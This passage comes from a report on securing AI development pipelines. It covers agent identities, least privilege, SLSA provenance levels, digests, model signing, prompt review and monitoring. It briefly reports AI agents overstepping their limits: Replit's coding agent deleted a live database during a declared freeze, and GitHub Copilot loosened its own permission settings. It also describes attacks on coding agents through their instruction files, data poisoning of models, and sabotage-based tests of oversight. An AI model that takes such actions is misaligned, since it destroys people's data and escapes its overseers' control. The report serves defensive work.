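When a coding agent uses an employee's login, the server can't give it fewer permissions than the employee or record its actions separately. Giving the agent its own account solves both problems. If someone hijacks the agent, the company can also disable that account without locking out the employee.

Microsoft's *Least privilege for AI agents* (2026) recommends giving each agent a dedicated identity with a named owner, an explicit purpose, and permissions for only the resources its task requires. Avakian gives similar advice and adds that companies should list every credential and connection an agent can use, then check what access each one actually gives. He says that if nobody can quickly identify which repositories an agent can write to, that is probably the first problem to fix.

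A company would need more than one account for its agents. The agent that sorted messages for Cline read text from strangers, while an agent that repairs code needs to edit files. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) observes that a single policy for a task can't give two agents working on it different authority, and proposes giving each agent its own permissions. A company could then prevent the agent that reads strangers' messages from running commands.

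In the OpenAI case, giving Codex a separate identity without access to the monorepo could have limited the damage, but it would not have prevented the break-in.

Agents with separate identities can still share a weakness. In Microsoft's system, several agents may log in with credentials held in one parent record. Compass Security warns that a thief who obtains those credentials may affect every agent under that parent. The pharmacy chain could therefore lose control of 50 carefully limited agents if one parent's credentials were stolen.

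Standards for these identities are still at an early stage. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) is a draft plan from NIST for a project on the subject. The plan drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), and NIST was still taking comments afterwards.

### Fresh confirmation for sensitive actions

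A server can require new proof that the right person is present before it allows a sensitive action. The user might have to read a description of the action and then touch a physical security key. Someone who has copied a token can't do this, so they may be able to read the code but can't approve a release.

LiteLLM probably needed this control in October. If approval had required the second engineer's security key, the stolen tokens would not have been enough.

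The server has to require the owner's confirmation before it deletes data. According to *Coding Agent Security* by kenhuangus, Replit's coding agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives in July 2025, during a declared "code and action freeze". The agent's credentials still worked during the freeze. A database that required the owner's confirmation for every deletion would have kept the records, however the model interpreted its instructions.

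Asking users for confirmation too often makes it a weaker control, because people who approve requests all day are likely to read them less carefully. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) reports that users of one coding agent approved 93% of its permission prompts. Most of those requests may have been harmless, so the figure doesn't show that people approved dangerous ones.

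Confirmation therefore suits rare actions with serious consequences, and developers already seem to treat such actions differently. In a survey for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), 56.1% of software practitioners said they would never give an agent full administrator rights, and 23.4% said they would never give one permission to delete. A company could refuse agents full administrator rights and require confirmation for deletions.

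### A control plane under its own credential

The token an agent uses for everyday work should not be able to change the limits on that work. If only a manager's separate login could raise the pharmacy chain's £500 limit, a thief with the ordering token would have to stay within that limit or steal another credential.

If OpenClaw's attacker had obtained a token that only allowed sending commands, they could still have sent them, but the commands would have run inside the sandbox and needed the user's approval. This assumes that the user kept the second credential, which could remove those restrictions, outside the browser.

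Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026), in *Permission Denied*, built this kind of separation to test coding agents under security restrictions. All of an agent's network traffic passed through a program that blocked unapproved sites, and the agent's account could not reconfigure it. Any program the agent started inherited the same limits. Before each run, the researchers checked that every restriction was active, and discarded the run if one was not.

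The same arrangement would have stopped GitHub Copilot from loosening its own permission settings. Copilot could have proposed a change, but a person would have had to apply it through another account.

### Authentication on by default

If software requires a login by default, an administrator who forgets a setup step gets a dashboard that nobody can open. Ray's old default required no login, so an administrator who forgot a step could expose a cluster and have no reason to notice.

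Newer software for agents has repeated part of the problem. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2025) made authorisation optional, and the July 2026 revision kept it optional. This is partly justified, because a tool that runs only on its user's own computer may not need a separate login. But a developer may later put the same tool on a network, as happened with many Ray clusters.

An unsafe default can also leave a company with no effective limit on where its agents log in, even if each agent has its own account. Microsoft warns customers that its login system allows every token request from an agent's identity unless they set a policy blocking unapproved agents.

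### Which control for which incident?

The table gives the access control that would have made the most difference in each case, and its probable effect.

| Incident | Control | Probable effect |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen Azure keys (Storm-2139) | Short-lived credentials tied to an identity | Limited it |
| Claude Mythos Preview | A list of approved accounts, checked on every request | Stopped it, if the reports are right |
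| Claude Code's source code | None; Anthropic published it by accident | No effect |
| OpenClaw's stolen token | A separate credential for the safety settings | Limited it |
| Open Ray clusters | Authentication on by default | Stopped most of the intrusions |
| OpenAI's private code | Sign-in tokens valid only for the forum | Stopped it at the forum |
| Codex branch names | GitHub tokens for one repository only | Limited it |
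| Amazon Q | A build token that could only read | Stopped the change to the code |
| CodeRabbit | A separate credential for each customer | Limited it to one customer |
| Cline | Publishing credentials that expire | Stopped the February release |
| LiteLLM, March 2026 | A publishing credential out of the scanner's reach | Stopped the release |
| Mercor | Unknown | Unknown |
| LiteLLM, October 2026 | Fresh confirmation for approving a release | Probably stopped it |
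| Grok, February and May 2025 | A second person's approval, enforced by the server | Probably stopped both changes |
| Grok, July 2025 | None; xAI made the change itself | No effect |
| ByteDance training runs | Permission to alter only one's own tasks | Unclear |
| Beijing deletion | Access that ends automatically on the deadline | Stopped it |

The public record is too thin to be sure which controls would have stopped several of these attacks. A list of approved accounts would not have kept the group away from Mythos if the contractor's account was on the list and the contractor shared it. Microsoft doesn't know how the thieves obtained all the Azure keys. If they had lasting access to customers' machines, they could have kept collecting new credentials.

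xAI has not explained how its employee got around the review in May. An approval rule would have helped only if it also covered emergency access to the live system. At ByteDance, the two sides disagree about which projects Tian interfered with and how, and no public account describes his permissions in detail. Mercor has not said whether the altered LiteLLM package led to the theft of its data.

A forum-only token would have defeated the attack that Hacktron's researchers carried out in July, but they might have found another that worked. An attacker who fails at one point may look for another, and these researchers had studied AI companies for months.

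### Do narrow permissions make agents less useful?

Researchers often don't know in advance which files will matter. A coding agent is useful partly because it can search a large codebase, try several approaches and run the code it finds. If it has to stop and ask for each new permission, the engineer may lose much of the time the agent was supposed to save, which matters at a company competing to build the next model.

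Deciding which permissions an agent needs can also be hard. A phone app has a developer who can declare that it uses the camera but not the contacts. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) points out that an agent may have only a user who types a request in plain language and knows little about security. In that case, nobody involved is well placed to list the permissions.

Davidovich and colleagues measured part of the cost. They gave 12 coding agents 89 tasks under three sets of rules and ran each combination three times. The loosest rules gave the agent full administrator rights. The next removed those rights, and the strictest also limited network access to an approved list and made most system folders read-only. Seven tasks became impossible under the strictest rules. On the other 82, the average results were:

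| Rules | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Full administrator rights | 72.5% |
| No administrator rights | 66.9% |
| Strictest rules | 65.1% |

Removing administrator rights caused most of the loss, and the further restrictions added less than two percentage points. The strictest rules also made every agent between 16% and 167% more expensive to run. In two tasks that the researchers examined closely, the typical cost roughly tripled, almost always because the agent spent its time building a workaround.

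Most of the losses came from 32 tasks whose standard solution no longer worked under the restrictions. Success on those tasks fell from 70.3% to 54.5%. On the other 50, it fell from 73.8% to 71.8%, which could be chance. A company could therefore run a known solution under its planned restrictions to find out where they will cause trouble before giving the task to an agent.

Davidovich and colleagues measured how much the restrictions hindered agents, but didn't test whether the restrictions stopped attacks. They also let agents read files freely, so their results don't show how much seeing only part of a monorepo would hinder an agent. They didn't tell the agents about the limits, and an agent that knew a site was unavailable might waste less time trying to reach it.

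Choosing permissions separately for each task can cut an agent's access much further, but it also causes more refusals. Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, tested this with 600 written tasks at an invented company. There were 15 possible permissions, with weights of 3, 2 or 1 according to their risk. An agent with all of them had an exposure of

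$$(4 \times 3) + (8 \times 2) + (3 \times 1) = 31$$

Limiting each agent to its department's permissions removed 27.9% of the weighted exposure. The reduction rose to 84.4% when a small AI model also read each task's description and predicted which of those permissions the task needed.

However, the system removed at least one required permission in 21% of the test tasks. Noyan had decided beforehand that a usable system should do this in fewer than 10% of tasks, and none of the tested settings met that standard. The 84.4% figure is also somewhat too high because it includes permissions that the system should not have removed. An attacker who can alter a task's description may also be able to obtain broader permissions. Because the test used an invented company, it is weak evidence of what would happen at an AI laboratory. No one seems to have published a comparable test at one.

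A company can restrict the actions that could do the most harm and still leave an agent much of its freedom. According to *Let the Agent Do It?*, GitHub's coding agent can save its work to its own branch but can't write directly to the main version of the code. The agent can still experiment, and a mistake stays on that branch until somebody merges it. When an agent needs another permission, a person can grant it for that task only.

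Limits on reading are harder to defend in this way, because searching widely is part of what makes the agent useful. An AI developer that keeps secret training methods beside its ordinary code has to either accept some loss of convenience or risk one stolen account exposing everything. The evidence so far isn't enough to tell how large the loss of convenience would be.

Several of the most useful controls barely restrict an agent. OpenAI's engineers didn't need the forum's tokens to open ChatGPT, and Amazon's build process didn't need permission to change code.

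## How can an unauthorised change be caught before or after release?

A developer can catch an unauthorised change by checking the software at each step between the repository and the customer. Access controls alone are not enough. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), a set of industry guidelines against software tampering, warns that access settings are "almost impossible to get right and keep right".

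Suppose an intruder already controls Priya's work account at the pharmacy chain and wants to delete the line about doses from the assistant's system prompt.

| Step | Check | How the intruder could still succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Merge | Another person reviews the change | The reviewer misses the problem, or the intruder controls that account too |
| Build | The build service records which source it used | The approved source already contains the change |
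| Deployment | The live servers accept only approved versions | The check covers the code but not the prompt |
| After release | Staff or software watch for unexpected changes | The change affects too few conversations to stand out |

### Who has to agree to a change?

Protected branches let the server refuse a merge that the right people have not approved. SLSA's *Source* grades how well a repository enforces such rules:

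| Source level | What it requires |
|---|---|
| 1 | Version control, so that every version has its own identifier |
| 2 | A complete history, with records of who made each change and when |
| 3 | Continuous enforcement of the organisation's own rules on chosen branches |
| 4 | Agreement from two trusted people to every change on a protected branch |

At level 4, the author can count as one of the two, so the intruder with Priya's account would need only one more approval, or one more stolen account, as in LiteLLM's October release.

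Some of the details close gaps that ordinary settings leave open. The two people must approve the final version of a change, so the intruder can't get a harmless edit approved and then replace it. If an administrator switches a rule off, the repository doesn't count as having enforced it continuously over that period. An intruder with an administrator's account could still switch the rule off for five minutes, but this would appear in the record.

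Under SLSA, only a human can be a trusted person, so changes made by a coding agent with its own account need approval from two people unless the organisation grants the agent an exception as a "trusted robot". SLSA reserves that term for automation whose identity and code no single party can influence. An agent that takes instructions from text written by strangers, as Cline's did, fits this description poorly.

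### Two reviewers who miss the same thing

Let $p$ be the chance that a reviewer misses a harmful change. If two reviewers make unrelated errors, the chance that both miss it is $p^2$. But their errors may be related, because both read the same misleading description or each assumes that the other has looked closely. If $r$ is the correlation between their errors, the chance becomes

$$p^2 + r\,p(1-p)$$

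The second term is the covariance of the two errors, which measures how far they occur together. When $r = 1$, the whole expression equals $p$, and the second reviewer adds nothing. The table uses invented numbers:

| Chance that each reviewer misses the change | Both miss it, $r = 0$ | Both miss it, $r = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4% | 12% |
| 40% | 16% | 28% |

With these figures, two hurried reviewers whose errors are correlated miss more than one careful reviewer, who misses 20%. A company that adds a second reviewer without giving either enough time may therefore gain little.

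Likewise, two AI reviewers that run on the same model probably share many blind spots, so a person and a model may make a better pair.

A company could estimate $p$ by planting harmless faults and counting how many its reviewers catch. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, describe a related proposal, *oversight red-teaming*, in which a company directs an AI system to sabotage experiments and checks whether its oversight detects the sabotage. They point out that this mostly tests automated oversight rather than what the people involved understand.

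### What happens to review when AI writes the code?

Reviewers have much more to read when AI writes most of the code. The most detailed evidence comes from a mid-sized business software company, which isn't an AI laboratory. In June 2025 its chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Among the 564 developers who were active in at least three months, the average number of pull requests opened per month rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. By then, the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as written by AI.

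The total number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times. Each reviewer therefore had about twice as many to handle, and the company moved much of the work to AI:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A review with a comment written by a person | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

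Reviewers had not become idle. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved roughly twice as many without comment. The growth in volume makes the decline in coverage more serious than the percentages suggest. If the shares and the volumes refer to the same periods, the number of pull requests that no person reviewed rose by a factor of about

$$\frac{0.32 \times 3.1}{0.11} \approx 9$$

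Two rough measures of quality changed little. The share of pull requests that the company merged gradually fell from 91% to 85%, and the share that reversed an earlier change fell slightly. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but caution that both measures miss defects, incidents and code that is hard to maintain.

The same figures show almost nothing about security. A steady merge rate could mean that reviewers approved good code or that they approved nearly everything. Engineers reverse a change after they notice a problem, and a competent attacker tries to hide it. The study did not look for malicious changes, which are rare, and ten of them among 196,212 pull requests would not have visibly altered either rate.

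*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that in open-source projects, 79.0% of merged pull requests written by people with AI had no review or comment from anyone except the contributor. Contributors who owned little of a project's code got approval faster, and with less scrutiny, than core members did. A defender would want the reverse, because an outsider using a stolen or newly created account would usually own little of the code. Bodkin and colleagues found that leading open-source AI projects were producing more code with fewer human review comments per line, and that the number of comments per line was far lower for accounts that run fleets of automated agents.

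No comparable figures are public for an AI developer's private code, but some employees have described a similar change. Bodkin and colleagues quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who wrote that he "barely look[s] at raw code anymore". They also cite Boris Cherny, the creator of Claude Code, who described Anthropic's current stage of AI adoption as one where people manage by exception, with automatic reviews as one of the safeguards.

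One remedy, so far only a proposal, is the *comprehension audit*. An independent auditor would pick a piece of work, and the people responsible for it would have to explain it without help from AI. If they couldn't, work on it would stop until they could, and any release that depends on it would have to wait. An insider's hidden change might come to light when a colleague has to explain code that neither of them wrote by hand. But auditors would sample only some of the work, and a skilled insider could give a convincing explanation of a harmful change.

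### How does a digest reveal a changed file?

A review protects customers only if they receive the version that the reviewer approved. Software can check this by comparing the *cryptographic digests* of the approved and released versions. A digest is a short string calculated from a file's entire contents. A common method, SHA-256, turns a file of any size into 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The digest of "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog" starts with d7a8fbb3. If a full stop is added, the digest starts with ef537f25.

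To check a file $x'$ against an approved file $x$, the software calculates the digest $H(x')$ and tests whether

$$H(x') = H(x)$$

If even one character differs, the digests will almost certainly differ. A random change has a one in $2^{256}$ chance, or about one in $10^{77}$, of leaving the digest the same, and nobody knows a practical way to construct such a change on purpose.

A digest shows that a file has changed, but not where, by whom or why. Correcting a spelling mistake in the pharmacy's prompt alters the digest as completely as deleting the line about doses. The comparison also fails if an intruder can replace both the file and the approved digest stored beside it, because the two will still match.

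Digital signatures deal with the second problem. The developer signs the digest with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. An intruder without the secret key can replace the file and calculate a new digest, but can't produce a valid signature for it.

Programmers can sign their commits, the individual changes they make to a repository, in the same way. Git lets people enter any name as a commit's author, but if the server requires signatures, an intruder can't pose as Priya just by typing her name. Git also calculates each version's identifier partly from the identifiers of earlier versions, so a secret edit to an old version would change every identifier after it.

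Signed commits give little protection if the signing key is stored on the laptop that the intruder has taken over, instead of on a physical security key. Wherever the key is stored, a valid signature shows only that somebody used it to sign that exact content, not who they were or whether they meant well.

### Was the release built from the approved source?

Reviewers approve source code, but customers usually install a package that a build service has made from it. Provenance connects the two. It is a verifiable record of which service made the package, from which source and by what process. SLSA's *Build* has three levels above zero:

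| Build level | What it requires | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A record of how the producer built the package | Honest mistakes, such as building from the wrong version |
| 2 | A hosted service that creates and signs the record | Tampering after the build |
| 3 | Builds that can't influence one another or reach the signing key | Tampering during the build |

A level 1 record is trivial to forge, so it offers no protection against an attacker. Level 2 would help against someone who steals a publishing token and uploads a package directly, as the attackers did with Cline and, in March, with LiteLLM. Such a package would have no signed record linking it to the project's build service. This protection works only if the registry or the user's software checks for the record and rejects packages without one.

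On 11 May 2026, attackers got past this check through the build service. They altered 84 package files belonging to TanStack, a family of open-source tools for building websites, and the malicious code then spread to more than 170 packages, including some from Mistral. According to SLSA (2026), the attackers took a genuine token from the build machine's memory, so the signed records on their packages were indistinguishable from real ones.

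The SLSA project disputes several reports that the malicious packages had valid level 3 records, because the service that built them did not isolate builds as level 3 requires. The project has an interest in defending its own standard, but its definitions support its position. Level 3 forbids one build from influencing another, and the attackers had planted files in a cache that builds shared.

Users could not have seen the difference by checking the signature. They would also have needed to know whether the build service met level 3, which an expert has to assess. SLSA therefore recommends trusting a small number of build services, examining them closely and letting software check the many packages they produce.

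Even perfect isolation would not have stopped LiteLLM's October release, because the intruders had approved their own change. A package's level also doesn't apply to the packages it includes. LiteLLM could have met level 3 while including a malicious package from somebody else, unless it checked that package's provenance too.

### What does a signed model prove?

A model's signature proves that the holder of a particular key signed those exact files. Signatures matter more for models than for ordinary programs, because reading the weights won't reveal tampering. Google (2025) calls a model an "uninspectable collection of weights" and recommends signatures so that users can check where a model came from.

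*An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) explains a common format for these signatures. OpenSSF is an industry foundation for open-source security. The signing program calculates a digest for every file in the model, lists the digests in a manifest, and signs the manifest. The user's software recalculates the digests and compares them with those in the manifest.

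As well as the weights, the manifest can cover configuration files, datasets and the tokenizer, which splits text into the pieces a model processes. The check would therefore fail if someone replaced only the configuration. A single signature covers the whole list, so an attacker also can't combine genuine files from two models and pass them off as one.

The signature can't reveal a flaw that was in the model before the developer signed it. If an insider corrupts the training data, the model may learn harmful behaviour, and the developer will then unknowingly sign the flawed model. Sharif's draft proposal for an internet standard cites, in passing, a 2025 finding that about 250 poisoned documents can compromise language models of every size tested. This illustrates why the records must start before training ends. Sharif also proposes signed records for the training data, which would show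 whether someone had altered the data after approval, but not whether the approved data was harmless.

Developers often compress a model's weights to make it cheaper to run, which changes the digest of every weight file. The compressed version so needs its own signature and a record of who made it and from which original. Sharif also cites research in which attackers altered compressed models without failing standard security checks in 88.7% of attempts.

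People who use a model through a website or an API never receive its files, so they can't check the files' signature themselves and must rely on the provider to do so.

### A check before the new version runs

Before a new version reaches customers, the server that will run it can make a final check. It calculates the version's digest and starts the version only if it finds a signed record for that digest, showing that the version came from reviewed source through the official build. An intruder who had taken over the release pipeline could then produce a different version but couldn't run it on the live servers.

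SLSA lists this as a use of its guidelines within a single company. A small company can confirm that it is running the code its staff tested and reviewed, and a large one can enforce two-person review for every change across thousands of employees. SLSA's example is Google's Binary Authorization for Borg. Borg is the software that runs programs across Google's data centres.

The list of approved versions needs its own protection. If Priya's account can add versions to it, an intruder using that account can approve any version. The list also has to exclude old versions with known flaws. Their signatures remain valid, so an intruder could otherwise bring back a weakness the company has fixed.

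Companies usually want a way to override the check in an emergency, and an intruder may try to use it. An override that immediately alerts several people is safer than one that is only recorded in a log.

### Why prompts and settings need the same checks

The pharmacy could apply all these checks to its code and still lose the line about doses from its prompt if its live servers read the prompt from a dashboard. Repository rules don't apply to edits made there, and the program's digest stays the same because the program hasn't changed. Filters and agent permissions can have the same gap.

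A developer can guard against unreviewed changes to a system prompt by keeping the prompt in the code repository, requiring its owner to approve edits, and adding its digest to the list of approved versions. The server would then refuse a prompt that nobody had reviewed. Publishing prompts, as xAI does, lets outsiders comment on them but doesn't stop the server from using an unreviewed one.

Prompts are harder to review than code in one respect, because a programmer can often work out what a line of code will do, but nobody can reliably predict how a model will respond to a new sentence. The review should therefore include asking the model the same test questions several times before and after the edit.

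For emergencies, the chain could let one person restore an earlier approved prompt but require two people for a new one. If the chain also removed bad prompts from the approved list, the intruder with Priya's account could then do no worse than restore an old prompt that was still on it.

Many coding agents keep notes and standing instructions in files that they read at the start of each task. An attacker who alters such a file can influence everything the agent does afterwards. The tl;dr sec security newsletter *Hugging Face Incident Black Hat Talk, CSS Bomb in your Inbox* (2026) summarises an article by Daniel Koifman on this type of attack. Scanners that search for known malicious code miss these attacks because the instructions are in ordinary language and the agent uses its own valid credentials. Koifman recommends watching these files for changes, comparing the agent's tool use with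 its normal behaviour and auditing its permissions.

### Watching for changes after release

Monitoring can catch changes that passed or bypassed every earlier check. The simplest method is to compare two lists that should match. A company can compare the versions on a public registry with those its pipeline built, and the digests of running programs and prompts with the approved ones. Within minutes, this comparison would have shown that Cline's unauthorised release was on the registry but not among the pipeline's builds.

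Testing the product's answers is less certain. Suppose an altered prompt affects a fraction $f$ of conversations, and staff check $n$ conversations chosen at random. The chance that they see none of the affected ones is

$$(1-f)^n$$

If an unauthorised change affects every conversation, checking one is enough. If it affects 1% of conversations, staff who check 100 will miss it 37% of the time, and they would need to check about 500 to reduce this to below 1%. The calculation assumes that they recognise a bad answer when they see one.

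Companies may also overestimate what their monitoring can detect. InfoQ (2026) reports that TanStack learned of the May attack from outside researchers rather than its own alerts. tl;dr sec describes a tool that looks for alarms that run on schedule, and so appear to be working on a dashboard, but can no longer detect anything. For example, someone may have moved the data, or the records may arrive after the alarm has finished checking that period.

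An intruder may also delete the logs, as LiteLLM's attackers did in October. SLSA recommends that permanently removing anything from a repository's history require an administrator and at least one other trusted person. Copying the logs to a system that engineers can't edit gives similar protection.

Users who wait before installing an update give other people time to detect an unauthorised change, and LiteLLM's makers plan to do this. GitHub's update service now waits three days before it proposes a new version of a package, according to tl;dr sec. That would have been long enough to avoid Cline's altered release and both of LiteLLM's. Waiting only works if someone else installs or examines the package in the meantime and, like pinning, it can delay security fixes.

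### What can a rollback undo?

Rolling back to an earlier version works quickly for a system prompt, a filter or a program on the developer's own servers, if the developer has kept that version and knows it was sound. Digests help because they identify exactly which version was running at a given time.

A rollback can't retrieve what has already left the company. If the pharmacy restores the line about doses after three hours, customers who asked during those hours will still have the bad answers, and it may have to contact them. Withdrawing a malicious package from a registry doesn't remove it from people's computers or cancel the passwords it has stolen. The developer must also find out how the intruder got in, or the same person may repeat the change.

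Weights are harder to restore when the damage happened during training. Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, as training proceeds. If an insider corrupts the training code in March and colleagues notice in June, every checkpoint since March may be affected. The developer needs a record of which code and data produced each checkpoint to find the last good one, and then has to pay to repeat the training from that point.

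### How widely have developers adopted these checks?

Developers can now obtain most of these tools, but there is little public evidence that AI companies use them. Review rules and signed commits are long-established features of code-hosting services, while the standards for source code and models are much newer. SLSA (2025) added its source levels in version 1.2 in November 2025, and was still developing separate levels for build environments and dependencies. Its format for reporting a repository's source level lists only levels 0 to 3, although the guidelines also define level 4.

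Some companies that distribute models have started to sign them. NVIDIA says it signs every model it hosts in its catalogue, using the OpenSSF format. IBM publishes signatures for its Granite models but calls the feature experimental and warns that it may change. A signature protects only the users who check it, and neither company says how many do.

GitHub has changed several defaults that attackers relied on. tl;dr sec reports that workflows started by untrusted users can now read the shared cache but not write to it, which closes a route like the one used against Cline. The npm registry has introduced *staged publishing*, in which a release needs approval with a second login factor as well as the pipeline's credentials.

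The leading AI developers disclose much less about their pipelines. Anthropic and OpenAI are both certified under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI systems. Bodkin and colleagues note that auditors for the standard check whether management processes exist, but not whether staff understand the work they approve.
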